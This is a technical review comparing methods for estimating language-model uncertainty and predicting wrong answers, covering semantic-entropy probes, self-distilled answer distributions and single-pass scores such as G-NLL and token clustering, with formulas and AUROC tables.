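$$\text{AUROC} \le 1 - q\left(1 - \frac{r}{2}\right)$$

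For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, Phillips and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.851 for semantic entropy and an accuracy of 70%. Even if every right answer had zero entropy, at most 30% of the model's errors could also have zero entropy, or 9% of all questions. If 70% of the right answers had zero entropy, the limits would be 23% of errors and 7% of questions. The true rates could be much lower.

The limit is loose when the AUROC is low. Semantic entropy for Qwen3 4B on MMLU has an AUROC of 0.605, which would allow up to 79% of errors to have zero entropy. Anyone with both the sampled answers and the reference answers can count consistent errors directly, and should do so before training a probe on semantic entropy.

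Some errors look consistent only because the sample is small. Suppose a model's top answer has probability 0.9. Ten independent samples will all give that answer 35% of the time, but 32 samples will do so only 3% of the time. If the model is semantically calibrated in Nakkiran and colleagues' sense, the top answer is wrong on 10% of such questions. Ten-sample labels therefore assign zero entropy to some questions where the model's answers do vary in meaning, and more samples would correct this.

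Sampling more answers doesn't help expose an error when the model gives the wrong answer with a probability near one. Such errors should be rare in a calibrated model, because answers with that probability are nearly always right. Nakkiran and colleagues found that preference training made one model much less calibrated, so these errors may be more common in models trained this way.

A semantic entropy probe may still flag a few consistent errors by accident, if its graded score is higher for questions that resemble others with varied answers. Phillips and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why their own model did better, on some measures, than the sampled spread it was trained to imitate. If so, the benefit comes from imperfect imitation and could shrink as the probe matches its target more closely.

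### Questions with many good answers, or only two

Semantic-entropy labels can also mislead on questions with several good answers, such as a request to name a river in Africa. The label can be "high" even when every sampled answer is right, so a system that declined to answer whenever the probe's score was high would refuse questions it could answer correctly.

Correctness labels work for this question only if the references cover the acceptable answers. If the only reference is "the Nile", a strict judge will mark "the Congo" wrong. OpenHalDet stores a list of acceptable answers for each question where the source dataset provides one, which helps if the list is reasonably complete. For a request with no fixed set of correct answers, such as suggesting a title for a story, neither correctness labels nor semantic-entropy labels measure the quality of the response.

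Yes-no questions cause the opposite problem. With two possible answers, semantic entropy can't exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats. If the threshold between low and high is 1.0, a model guessing at random between "yes" and "no" gets a "low" label. A dataset that mixes yes-no questions with open ones therefore trains the probe to treat some pure guesses as certain. Setting a separate threshold for each type of question would fix this, as would dividing the entropy by its maximum for that type.

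### Combining the two labels

If both references and sampled answers are available, a developer doesn't have to choose. The two labels together separate four cases.

| | Answer is right | Answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Low semantic entropy | The model probably knows the answer | Consistent error |
| High semantic entropy | Several good answers, or a lucky guess | The model is unsure and guessed wrong |

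The simplest combined label is the share of sampled answers that are right. It avoids both blind spots, because it is 0 for the Sydney question and, if the judge accepts any African river, 1 for the river question. It is also less noisy than a label from a single sampled answer. If the model is right 60% of the time, a label from one answer has a standard deviation of 0.49, while the average of ten has a standard deviation of 0.15.

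Kadavath and colleagues used several sampled answers per question to train the P(IK) classifier in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). Ostmeier and colleagues list its AUROC on TriviaQA as 0.864 for a 52-billion-parameter model, which isn't directly comparable with the scores above because the model and set-up differ.

This label needs reference answers, and a probe could still learn dataset-specific features from it. A share of 0 also doesn't show whether the model repeats one wrong answer or gives several different ones. This can matter because a system might look up the answer when the model's answers disagree, but nothing would trigger a lookup when the model gives the same wrong answer every time.

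Another approach is to train one probe on each kind of label and add their scores. If both probes are linear and read the same hidden state, running the combination takes no more computation than running one probe. Suppose the probes have weights *w*₁ and *w*₂, and their scores are multiplied by *a* and *b* and added before conversion to probabilities. The sum equals the score of a single probe with weights *aw*₁ + *bw*₂ (the constants combine in the same way). The developer only has to choose *a* and *b*, which takes far fewer labelled questions than training thousands of weights.

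A developer could also start from a semantic entropy probe trained on many unlabelled questions and adjust it with a few correctness labels:

$$\min_w \; \sum_i \text{loss}(y_i,\, w \cdot h_i) + \lambda\,\lVert w - w_{\text{SE}} \rVert^2$$

Here *y*ᵢ records whether answer *i* is wrong, *h*ᵢ is its hidden state and *w*_SE holds the weights of the semantic entropy probe. A very large λ leaves that probe unchanged, and a λ of zero gives an ordinary correctness probe. The values of λ, *a* and *b* should be chosen on questions from a dataset that neither probe was trained on, because using familiar questions would favor features that fail on other datasets.

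These are standard ways of combining models, but the comparisons in this section don't test them. They would be most useful if the two probes make different mistakes. The probes' similar scores on TriviaQA don't show whether they do, because two probes with the same AUROC can miss the same errors or different ones. Counting the errors that only one probe catches would show how much a combination could gain.

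### Choosing a label

Correctness labels are better when reliable references exist and the probe will face questions much like its training questions. Judging by Phillips and colleagues' averages, the expected gain is about one point of AUROC on factual questions and five on exam questions. Correctness labels are also preferable for reasoning tasks and for any use where consistent errors do the most harm, as when a medical system repeats a common misconception in every sample.

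Semantic-entropy labels make more sense when nobody knows what users will ask, or when reference answers cover only one narrow dataset. In Kossen and colleagues' tests, probes trained on these labels beat probes trained on correctness labels on unseen datasets in all six settings, by 2.2 to 10.5 points. The models dated from 2023 and 2024 and gave brief factual answers, so the size of the gain may differ for newer models or longer responses. Semantic-entropy labels are also the only option when there are no reference answers, unless someone pays to have the model's answers checked.

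A few hundred labelled questions from the intended use are more useful than either rule. In Phillips and colleagues' experiments, an AUROC measured on 1,000 test questions is uncertain by about 1.5 points, which implies about 3.4 points with 200 questions. Two hundred questions are therefore enough to detect a ten-point gap between the probes, but not a two-point gap. Scoring both probes on the same questions reduces the uncertainty in their difference, because an unusually hard set of questions tends to lower both scores.

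The choice of labels can also depend on the probe's purpose. If another training process needs an estimate of semantic entropy, a probe trained on correctness labels is unsuitable, even when it predicts errors better.

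## Can a small model predict the whole range of answers in advance?

A probe that outputs one number can predict how much a model's answers will vary, but not what the answers will be. Suppose a model answers one question with "Sydney" half the time and "Canberra" half the time, and another with "1912" half the time and "1913" half the time. Both questions have a semantic entropy of 0.69 nats. A system that predicted the answers themselves would also indicate that the first question is a choice between two cities, and that "penicillin" is not a plausible answer to either question.

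Phillips and colleagues try to predict this range of answers from the prompt, using a method they call Semantic Self-Distillation. Distillation trains a small model, the student, to reproduce the results of a more compute-intensive process, the teacher. Here the teacher is a set of 32 answers sampled from the language model.

### From sampled answers to a predicted distribution

Training takes four steps.

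1. Sample 32 answers at temperature 1 to each of 4,000 prompts.
2. Convert each answer to a vector of 128 numbers with an embedding model, then reduce it to 16 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the answers vary most.
3. Run the language model over the prompt and store the last token's hidden state at one layer.
4. Train a small neural network to predict, from that hidden state, how the answer vectors are distributed.

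The predicted distribution is a mixture of *K* Gaussians, each a cloud of points that is densest at its centre. Ideally, each cloud covers one possible answer. For a hidden state *h* and an answer vector *z*, the probability density is

$$q(z \mid h) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k(h)\; \mathcal{N}\bigl(z;\, \mu_k(h),\, \Sigma_k(h)\bigr)$$

The network outputs the weights π, which add up to one, the centres μ, and the widths of each cloud, whose squares form the diagonal matrix Σ. Training makes the sampled answers as probable as possible under this distribution:

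$$\max \sum_{x} \frac{1}{32} \sum_{s=1}^{32} \log q\bigl(z^{(s)} \mid h(x)\bigr)$$

If half the answers to a prompt lie near one point and half near another, a student with two clouds does best by centring one on each point and giving each cloud a weight of 0.5. The students have 0.6 million to 10 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the language models' size.

### Computing an entropy from the mixture

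Ordinary entropy has no exact formula for a mixture of Gaussians, so Phillips and colleagues use the order-2 Rényi entropy, which does:

$$H_2 = -\log \int q(z \mid h)^2\, dz = -\log \sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} \pi_i \pi_j\, \mathcal{N}(\mu_i;\, \mu_j,\, \Sigma_i + \Sigma_j)$$

For example, two clouds in one dimension might each have a width of 1 and a weight of 0.5, with their centres 2 apart. The density in the formula is 0.282 for a cloud paired with itself and 0.104 for the two different clouds. The sum is 0.5 × 0.282 + 0.5 × 0.104 = 0.193, and the entropy is 1.65. The table shows how the entropy changes with the distance between the centres and the weights of the clouds.

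| Weights | Distance between centres | *H*₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 1.27 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 2 | 1.65 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 6 | 1.96 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 6 | 1.46 |

Two answers with similar meanings therefore add less entropy than two unrelated ones. Once the clouds no longer overlap, moving them further apart doesn't change the entropy, and two equally likely answers add ln 2, as in semantic entropy.

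Rare answers affect *H*₂ less than they affect semantic entropy, because the integral measures how likely two random draws are to coincide. In the earlier example, with one meaning at 75% and 25 others at 1% each, *H*₂ is 0.57 if we ignore the widths. That is lower than the 0.69 for an even split between two meanings, although semantic entropy is higher for the earlier example.

The widths of the clouds can also affect the score more than the number of competing answers does. Making a cloud 10% wider in all 16 dimensions adds 16 × ln 1.1, or 1.52, to the score, more than twice what a second equally likely answer adds. So a high score can mean either several distinct answers or one wide cloud. The best student for Ministral 8B had only one cloud, so it can't have represented competing answers separately.

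### Measuring the spread of the samples directly

To judge the student, we need to know how well the sampled embeddings predict errors themselves. Grewal, Bonilla and Bui (2024), in *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings*, measure their spread as one minus the average cosine similarity between pairs of answers:

$$SEU(x) = 1 - \frac{2}{M(M-1)} \sum_{i<j} \cos(e_i, e_j)$$

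where *M* is the number of answers and *e*ᵢ is the embedding of answer *i*. If two of three answers have a similarity of 0.97 and the third has a similarity of 0.40 to each of them, the average is 0.59 and the score is 0.41. Small differences in wording, which can mislead an entailment model, have little effect.

For vectors of length one, this score equals their total variance, so it ranks questions in the same order as the vectors' standard deviation. Phillips and colleagues use the standard deviation after reducing the vectors to 16 dimensions, and call it teacher dispersion.

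The two papers report different results on how well such measures work. Grewal and colleagues sampled five answers per question at temperature 0.5 and found that their measure matched or beat semantic entropy for all nine combinations of model and dataset. Phillips and colleagues sampled 32 answers at temperature 1 and got a mean AUROC on TriviaQA of 0.699 for teacher dispersion and 0.804 for semantic entropy. The reduction to 16 dimensions explains part of this gap, since teacher dispersion reached 0.757 with all 128. Differences in the number of samples, temperature and correctness checks may explain the rest.

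### When the student beats its teacher

The table compares how well the student's entropy and teacher dispersion predict wrong answers, as AUROC.

| Model | TriviaQA: student / teacher | MMLU: student / teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.677 / 0.683 | 0.571 / 0.635 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.699 / 0.732 | 0.649 / 0.631 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.687 / 0.696 | 0.638 / 0.690 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.737 / 0.666 | 0.638 / 0.671 |
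| Ministral 8B | 0.749 / 0.743 | 0.636 / 0.651 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 0.711 / 0.699 | 0.620 / 0.623 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.700 / 0.676 | 0.607 / 0.628 |

On TriviaQA, the student beats the sampled answers it learned from for four of the seven models. On MMLU, it does so only for Qwen3 4B. Each score is uncertain by nearly two points, so only the seven-point lead for Llama 3.2 3B is clear. The student leads for all seven models on TriviaQA, by 2 to 10 points, when scored by the area under the precision–recall curve. This measure depends more on how many of the highest-scoring questions have wrong answers.

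A student can outperform its teacher because it learns from many prompts, whereas teacher dispersion uses only the 32 answers to one prompt. Like semantic entropy, dispersion is zero for a consistent error, such as naming Sydney as Australia's capital in the same words every time. But if similar prompts in the training set had varied answers, the student may predict a wider distribution for Australia's capital than for France's. Phillips and colleagues think this smoothing across similar prompts probably contributes to the student's advantage. They could test this by scoring only the questions with zero dispersion. Teacher dispersion is the same for all of these questions, so its AUROC is 0.5, and any higher AUROC for the student would support their explanation.

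The comparison also favours the student in two ways. The student did best with 16 dimensions (0.708 on average), but the teacher did worst there, and the teacher's 0.757 with 128 dimensions is well above the student's best. The reported students seem to be the best of many designs, chosen by the same scores that are reported as results. For three models, Phillips and colleagues give averages over 16 designs: 0.660 for Qwen3 4B, 0.712 for Llama 3.2 3B and 0.721 for Ministral 8B. By these averages, Ministral's student falls behind its teacher, while Llama 3.2 3B's stays ahead.

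The student gives no better warning before the model answers than a simpler probe does. On TriviaQA, the same paper's single-number probes, which read the same kind of hidden state, scored five or six points higher than the student. On MMLU, the semantic entropy probe did about as well as the student.

The student also loses some accuracy on new kinds of question, where its AUROC falls by an average of 0.04 to 0.05 between TriviaQA and MMLU. Scores on MMLU were already low, so a fall from 0.64 to 0.59 removes more than a third of the student's advantage over guessing.

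### Which answers fit the prompt?

A full distribution, unlike a single number, can score a particular answer. The system embeds the answer and computes its density under the predicted mixture. Phillips and colleagues tested whether this score could tell a model's own answer from an answer to a randomly chosen other prompt. The AUROC was above 0.95 for five of the seven models on each dataset, and the lowest was 0.895. When the student had trained on the other dataset, the AUROC fell to between 0.75 and 0.84. Phillips and colleagues suggest using the score to catch tampered entries in a store of saved answers or to filter retrieved text.

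This test is easy because an answer to another prompt is often about another subject or of the wrong kind, such as a date instead of a person. Phillips and colleagues give no simpler baseline, such as the similarity between the prompt's embedding and the answer's.

The same score barely separates right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.56 to 0.62 on TriviaQA and 0.52 to 0.58 on MMLU. This is to be expected, because the student learned which answers the model tends to give, and the answer under test is the model's own low-temperature answer. If the model usually outputs "Sydney", that answer gets a high density even though it is wrong.

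Phillips and colleagues tested the student on multiple-choice questions, although it had seen only the model's open-ended answers. For each question, they had it pick the option with the highest density out of four. It was right on 29% to 36% of questions. Guessing would get 25%, and the models themselves got 36% to 55% when answering without the options. The distribution therefore identifies the general area of a plausible answer but is much less reliable for choosing between answers within that area.

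For Ministral 8B, the small model's predicted mean was closer to the average of the sampled answers than Ministral's own low-temperature answer was on 58% of questions, and on 77% of the questions Ministral got wrong. The comparison favours the small model because a predicted mean can fall between several answers, as the average itself can. If the samples are split between Sydney and Canberra, for example, their average may not correspond to any city.

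### Why some models resist distillation

Phillips and colleagues define a student's fidelity as the rank correlation between its entropy and teacher dispersion. Across models and student designs, fidelity had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the AUROC for predicting errors, so students that imitate the samples more closely tend to predict errors better. Many of the students share the same seven language models, so this is weaker evidence than the same number of independent students would provide.

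Fidelity also can't explain the largest gain. Llama 3.2 3B's students had lower average fidelity than Ministral's, but the best of them beat its teacher by seven points, while Ministral's best student beat its teacher by less than one.

Phillips and colleagues attribute the low fidelity to the chosen hidden state, because larger students did no better. Widening the network from 128 to 1,024 units lowered the mean AUROC slightly, from 0.662 to 0.649. However, these students all had the same basic design, and a different design might extract more information from the same hidden states.

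A probe's accuracy can depend on its design. *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2026) trains probes to predict the distribution of the next number a language model would write after a series of numbers. Using the same hidden states, a standard neural network predicted the average of the model's answers with a mean squared error of 0.0092, while a network that first predicted the order of magnitude and then the value within it had an error of 0.0061. Piskorz and colleagues warn that a probe's failure doesn't necessarily mean the information is missing.

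### Predicting a distribution of numbers

Numbers need no embedding model, because the distance between 1912 and 1913 is already known. Piskorz and colleagues describe the distribution by seven quantiles, which are values that a given share of the answers fall below. For a share τ, a predicted quantile *q* and a sampled answer *y*, the training loss is

$$\max\bigl(\tau (y - q),\; (1-\tau)(q - y)\bigr)$$

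With τ = 0.95, an answer 10 above the prediction *q* gives a loss of 9.5, and an answer 10 below it gives a loss of 0.5. The average loss is lowest when 95% of the answers fall below *q*. The interval between the 5% and 95% quantiles should contain 90% of the model's answers.

For Llama 2 7B on artificial data, the probe's 90% intervals contained about 91% of sampled answers, and its 50% intervals contained between 48% and 53%. The predicted and sampled widths were also strongly correlated across series, so the probe generally predicted wider intervals when the model was more uncertain. The average coverage alone would not show this, because it could come from intervals that were too wide for some series and too narrow for others.

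Reading the series and running a probe took 0.034 seconds, compared with 1.59 seconds to sample one number and 3.28 seconds to sample 100. A probe for the mean predicted the true next value about as accurately as the average of 20 to 25 samples.

These probes read the last eight layers, while the students of Phillips and colleagues read only one. The probes also had far more training data. Their combined dataset had about 66,000 series with 100 samples each, or 6.6 million sampled answers, compared with 128,000 for the students. Because of these differences, comparing the results does not fairly measure how much easier numbers are to predict than text.

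The probe's intervals were less reliable on unfamiliar data. On real series, such as airline passengers and births, its 90% intervals contained 88.5% of answers when it had trained on series from the same collections. This fell to 82.1% for collections it had not seen, and to 67.7% when it had trained only on artificial data. Piskorz and colleagues suspect that the main cause is the range of the numbers, which ran from thousandths to trillions. Intervals that are too narrow make the model look more certain than it is.

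### Learning from one text per question

Grewal and colleagues also built a version of their measure that avoids sampling several answers even during training. For each text, a small network reads the language model's internal representation and outputs a Gaussian over a hidden vector *z*. Another small network tries to reconstruct the embedding *e* of the whole text from *z*. Training minimises

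$$\mathrm{KL}\bigl[q(z \mid x)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\bigr] - \mathbb{E}_{q}\bigl[\log p(e \mid z)\bigr]$$

The first term penalises Gaussians that differ from the standard Gaussian, and the second rewards accurate reconstruction. Researchers call this approach amortised because the network learns once how to make estimates that would otherwise require a separate calculation for each text. Grewal and colleagues fine-tuned the language models themselves on TriviaQA with this objective.

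At each token of a new answer, the system draws several vectors from the predicted Gaussian and computes their average cosine similarity. The final score is one minus the median of these averages, adjusted for the answer's length. Drawing vectors takes almost no computation compared with generating more answers.

This training may not make the Gaussian's width reflect uncertainty. If the reconstruction network is linear, the width that minimises the loss is the same for every text, however much the answers vary. The centre still carries information because it averages over the possible answers. If two equally likely answers correspond to the vectors (3, 0) and (0, 3), the centre is (1.5, 1.5), whose length is 2.1 instead of 3. Random draws around a shorter vector differ more in direction, so their cosine similarity is lower. This may be why Grewal and colleagues found the cosine score more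 robust than the Gaussian's entropy, which depends only on its width.

The amortised score beat the length-normalised log-probability of a single answer for all three models on both test datasets. It was generally worse than the version with five sampled answers, although the two were comparable for Mistral 7B.

### Writing several answers in one response

A small model that reads only the prompt has to predict what answer a chain of reasoning will reach. In *Dist2ill*, Zhao, Tsang and colleagues (2025) instead train the language model to write several chains of reasoning in a single response, each with its own answer. A small network then reads the hidden state at the marker that ends each answer and assigns that answer a probability.

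To build the training data, Zhao and colleagues sample many solutions to each problem and count the final answers. They keep the most common answers and put the rest into a group called "others". If 12 of 20 solutions give the answer 15, five give 12 and three give other numbers, the targets could be 0.60 for 15, 0.25 for 12 and 0.15 for "others". For each answer they keep, they also pick one solution that reached it as the reasoning to imitate.

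They measure the result with expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between the probability given to an answer and how often answers with that probability are right. An ordinary single answer comes without a probability, so they treat it as certain. The table gives ECE in percentage points for Qwen3 4B.

| Method | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary answer | 16.4 | 83.3 |
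| Dist2ill, one response | 9.0 | 40.2 |
| Three separate samples | 9.6 | 43.5 |
| 100 separate samples | 3.2 | 19.5 |

One response is thus about as well calibrated as three separate samples, but much less so than 100. On MATH-500, it uses 1,013 tokens, about half the 2,057 used by three samples. An ordinary answer uses 754.

The training seems to make the model slightly worse at mathematics. On MATH-500, a Dist2ill response included at least one right answer for 79.8% of problems, while a single ordinary answer was right for 83.6%. The larger Qwen3 8B fell less, from 84.6% to 82.8%. A probe avoids this risk because it leaves the language model unchanged.

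### Sampling at use and sampling in training

Semantic Self-Distillation, the numerical probes and Dist2ill avoid repeated sampling at inference, but their training targets still come from many sampled answers per prompt. Learning to predict a distribution may require more samples per prompt than learning to predict a single number, because two samples can show that a model's answers disagree but not whether a third answer is also common. Piskorz and colleagues needed up to ten hours on rented GPUs to generate the data for each range of numbers, which they list as one of their method's limitations.

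The amortised method of Grewal and colleagues is the exception, since it needs only one embedding per training text. However, it requires fine-tuning and is generally less accurate than the sampled version.

Checking a distilled student model also takes sampled answers. Phillips and colleagues recommend measuring a student's fidelity on held-out prompts before using it. With 1,000 prompts and 32 answers each, that takes another 32,000 answers for every language model that gets its own student.

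## What can be read from a single answer without training a probe?

The distilled models of Phillips, Piskorz, Zhao and their colleagues still need sampled answers for training. Several other methods compute an uncertainty score directly from the token probabilities of a single answer, or from the activations that produce them. Most of these methods need neither sampled answers nor correctness labels.

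### The probability of the greedy answer

The simplest score depends on how probable the model's own answer was. Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter (2024), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*, propose G-NLL, the negative log-likelihood of the greedy answer *ŷ*:

$$\text{G-NLL} = -\sum_t \log p(\hat y_t \mid \hat y_{<t}, x)$$

If the greedy answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, the whole answer has a probability of 0.684 and a G-NLL of 0.38 nats. The score is zero when the model gives every token a probability of one.

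Other researchers had already used this number as a baseline when Aichberger and colleagues derived it from the theory that also gives entropy. The theory starts from a scoring rule, which assigns a penalty to a set of predicted probabilities once the outcome is known. A model's uncertainty is the expected penalty when the outcome is drawn from its own probabilities. Under the logarithmic rule, the penalty for an outcome *y* is −log *p*(*y*), so the expected penalty is the entropy. If the outcomes are meanings instead of strings, the same rule gives semantic entropy.

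The zero-one rule is cruder. The penalty is 0 if the outcome is the model's most probable answer *y*\*, and 1 if it is anything else, so the expected penalty is

$$p(y^*)\cdot 0 + \bigl(1 - p(y^*)\bigr)\cdot 1 = 1 - p(y^*)$$

For the three-token answer above, this score is 0.316, provided that no other answer is more probable. Using −log *p*(*y*\*) instead leaves the ranking of questions unchanged and avoids very small numbers. The zero-one rule requires the probability of only one answer, whereas entropy requires the whole distribution, but the zero-one score does not depend on how the remaining probability is divided.

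Greedy decoding does not always find the most probable answer. Suppose the first token is "A" with probability 0.6 or "B" with probability 0.4. If the best continuation of "A" has probability 0.5 and "B" has only one possible continuation, the greedy answer starts with "A" and has probability 0.30, while the answer starting with "B" has probability 0.40. Aichberger and colleagues tested how much this matters on TriviaQA. The likelihood of the greedy answer predicted errors much better than the likelihood of a randomly sampled answer. Beam search, which keeps several partial answers at each step, did only slightly better than greedy decoding.

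A more serious problem is that G-NLL treats paraphrases as different answers. In Kuhn and colleagues' example about the capital of France, the most probable answer is "Paris". Semantic entropy is 0.94 when the next most probable answer is "Rome" and 0.33 when it is "It's Paris", but G-NLL is 0.69 in both cases.

A low G-NLL guarantees that most sampled answers would agree, but a high one can mean either that the model is uncertain about the fact or that the fact can be worded in many ways. Aichberger and colleagues point out that the zero-one rule also works for meanings if it uses the probability of the largest semantic cluster. But estimating that probability requires sampling several answers, which G-NLL avoids.

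Longer answers also tend to get higher scores. If the three tokens above follow a five-token opening whose tokens each have probability 0.9, G-NLL rises from 0.38 to 0.91. Averaging over tokens removes this effect but reduces the influence of the token that matters in longer answers. A name with probability 0.5 adds 0.23 to the average of a three-token answer and only 0.03 to that of a 20-token answer.

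### Looking for the least certain token

Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, deal with this dilution by combining the average with the maximum. At each step of the answer, they compute the entropy of the next-token probabilities. They then compare the answer's mean entropy *h̄* and its highest entropy *h*max with a reference collection of token entropies from correct answers. If *F*(*h*) is the share of reference tokens with an entropy of at most *h*, the Calibrated Entropy Score is

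$$\text{CES} = \sqrt{F(\bar h)\, F(h_{\max})}$$

Suppose 85% of the reference tokens have an entropy of at most 0.7, and 97% have an entropy of at most 1.8. An answer with token entropies of 0.1, 0.2 and 1.8 has a mean of 0.7 and a score of 0.91. An answer with an entropy of 0.7 at all three tokens has the same mean but a score of 0.85.

Building the reference from only correct answers requires correctness labels. Villani and colleagues also build it from unlabelled answers, which works when errors are rare. If 10% of the reference tokens come from wrong answers, *F* is off by at most 0.1, apart from sampling error. If half come from wrong answers, *F* could be off by up to 0.5.

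Their theory treats the token entropies in an answer as independent draws and predicts that detection improves quickly with length, so short factual answers benefit least. The maximum token entropy also tends to rise with length, because a longer answer has more places where the next token could be uncertain. Token entropy has the same problem with paraphrases as G-NLL. If a model splits its probability between starting with "Paris" and starting with "It's", the entropy at the first token is high, even if both answers would name the same city.

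### Adding up tokens that mean the same

Next-token probabilities show some of the wordings that compete with an answer. If the model writes "television", it may have given nearly as much probability to "TV". *Semantic Token Clustering for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models* (Cao, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) introduced Semantic Token Clustering, which counts such alternatives as support for the answer.

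The method prepares the clusters once for each language model. It joins the vectors that the model uses to represent each token at its input and output, then groups the vocabulary into 16,000 clusters of tokens with similar joined vectors. One cluster for Llama 3 8B contains "TV", "Television" and "televis", with and without capitals or a leading space. The method leaves common function words and numerals out of the clusters.

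When the model generates an answer, the method finds two sets of tokens at each step *i*. One contains the tokens in the same cluster as the token the model chose. The other contains every token that matches the beginning of the remaining answer, ignoring capitals and spaces, so "tele" counts if the answer continues with "television". With *T*ᵢ as the union of the two sets, the score is

$$S = 1 - \prod_i \sum_{t \in T_i} p(t \mid y_{<i}, x)$$

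If the answer is the single token "television" with probability 0.50, and the alternatives are "TV" with 0.30, "tele" with 0.08 and "radio" with 0.12, then the first three mean the same thing and their probabilities add up to 0.88. The uncertainty is therefore 0.12, not the 0.50 given by the answer's own probability.

The method recognises only alternatives at the same position. The probability of "It's Paris" therefore still counts against the answer "Paris", because "It's" is neither a synonym of "Paris" nor the start of that word.

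Clusters could also merge tokens that give different answers. Cao and colleagues exclude numerals because numbers with similar vectors need not be equal, but the names of two Australian cities might also have similar vectors. Their tests suggest that such merging rarely matters with ordinary settings, since halving the number of clusters changed no AUROC by more than 0.001. But a clustering rule that joins groups whenever their two closest members are similar can form very large clusters. With that rule, the AUROC for Llama 3 8B on NQ fell from 0.777 to 0.652, below the 0.743 from using the answer's plain probability.

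Claim-conditioned probability, which Fadeeva and colleagues introduced in 2024, also accounts for meaning in a single answer. It scores the answer's tokens using an entailment model, so it doesn't rely on fixed clusters that give "bank" the same meaning in every sentence. However, the entailment model has to run for every answer. Neither method needs correctness labels.

### Scores from attention, layers and gradients

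Ostmeier and colleagues' attention spread, 1 − Σ*p*ⱼ² for the weights *p*ⱼ of one attention head, also works without a trained probe. Averaging it over all heads gives one number per answer. The reason to expect a link with errors comes from training. A head computes raw scores for the preceding tokens and converts them into weights with the softmax function. The derivatives of the weights with respect to the scores form the matrix

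$$J = \mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top, \qquad \mathrm{tr}(J) = \sum_j (p_j - p_j^2) = 1 - \sum_j p_j^2$$

The spread therefore measures how easily a small change would alter the head's weights. Ostmeier and colleagues suggest that training concentrates a head's attention where the model has learned an association well, so diffuse attention indicates an answer with less support in the training data.

They tested part of this on five checkpoints from the training of OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, using 1,000 TriviaQA questions. Between checkpoints, the spread of attention fell more on the tenth of questions whose correct answers gained the most probability than on the rest. The difference was 0.0035 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is small but statistically clear. It connects concentrated attention with learning, but doesn't by itself show that diffuse attention produces wrong answers.

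Other methods use disagreement between layers. *FLUE*, by Gao, Gong and colleagues, builds on the observation that neighbouring layers in the upper half of a language model have similar hidden states. It selects a run of layers whose hidden states have a cosine similarity of at least 0.75 and converts each hidden state into scores for every token in the vocabulary. For each token, it then draws random weights that add up to one and takes the weighted sum of the token's scores across the layers. Repeating this many times gives many slightly different predictions from one pass through the model. A token counts as uncertain if its weighted sums vary. For example, if "Paris" scores 6 at every selected layer, every sum is 6, but if it scores 2, 4 and 6, the sums vary.

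Gao and colleagues prove that the mixes match those from dropout, an established method that switches off random parts of a network and runs it repeatedly. The proof covers the limit in which the layers become identical and the random weights become equal. The mixes don't vary in that limit, so the proof gives little support for the settings people would use. FLUE also needs some training, because a learned model combines the token uncertainties into a score for the whole answer.

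Bu, Zou and colleagues, in *Sampling-Free Uncertainty Quantification via Hidden State Dynamics in Language Models*, estimate uncertainty from how the hidden states change from layer to layer during generation. They report that this signal separates right answers from wrong ones better than existing methods on several question-answering datasets. This need not contradict Kim and colleagues' negative result, which concerned the probability of a single token.

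Another possible source of uncertainty estimates is the size of the model's gradients, which *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) uses. The gradient of −log *p*(*y*) shows how changes to the model's weights would make token *y* more or less probable. At the output layer, the gradient with respect to the logits is the vector of next-token probabilities minus a vector with 1 for *y* and 0 for every other token. If *y* is drawn from those probabilities, the expected squared length of this difference is 1 − Σ*p*ⱼ², which is the formula for attention spread applied to next-token probabilities.

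Computing this gradient requires no correctness labels, since *y* comes from the model. Gradients for the full network require a backward pass, which takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass over the same text. When the model wrongly gives "Sydney" a probability close to one as the capital of Australia, the difference at the output layer is close to zero, and the gradients further back are usually small as well. A gradient score would therefore tend to miss consistent errors, as semantic entropy does.

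### Accuracy and cost beside sampled semantic entropy

The table gives each method's mean AUROC for predicting wrong answers, alongside semantic entropy's mean AUROC in the same experiments. The experiments used different models, datasets and correctness judges, so only numbers in the same row are comparable.

| Score | Correctness labels | Added running time | AUROC | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
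| G-NLL | None | Almost none | 0.721 | 0.707 |
| Semantic Token Clustering | None | 0.5% to 7% | 0.809 | 0.773 |
| Claim-conditioned probability | None | 62% to 221% | 0.802 | 0.773 |
| FLUE | Has a learned component | No extra pass | 0.792 | 0.802 |
| Mean attention spread | None | Under 1% | 0.736 | Not compared |

Aichberger and colleagues tested six models on TriviaQA, NQ and SVAMP, and compared G-NLL with several versions of entropy computed from ten samples. The table shows discrete semantic entropy, the best of these versions. G-NLL had the highest AUROC in 13 of 18 settings, but its overall lead was only 1.4 points. On full-sentence answers, its lead depended on the two Llama 3.1 models that had only been pretrained, where it was 5 and 8 points ahead. On the other four models, discrete semantic entropy averaged 0.616 and G-NLL 0.601. Three of those four had been trained to follow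 instructions, so G-NLL's advantage on sentences may not carry over to the models most people use.

Cao and colleagues compared all their methods on six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

| Score | NQ | TriviaQA | WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic Token Clustering | 0.794 | 0.889 | 0.745 |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.788 | 0.883 | 0.735 |
| Probability of the greedy answer | 0.753 | 0.873 | 0.718 |
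| The same, averaged over tokens | 0.721 | 0.872 | 0.689 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.774 | 0.833 | 0.714 |

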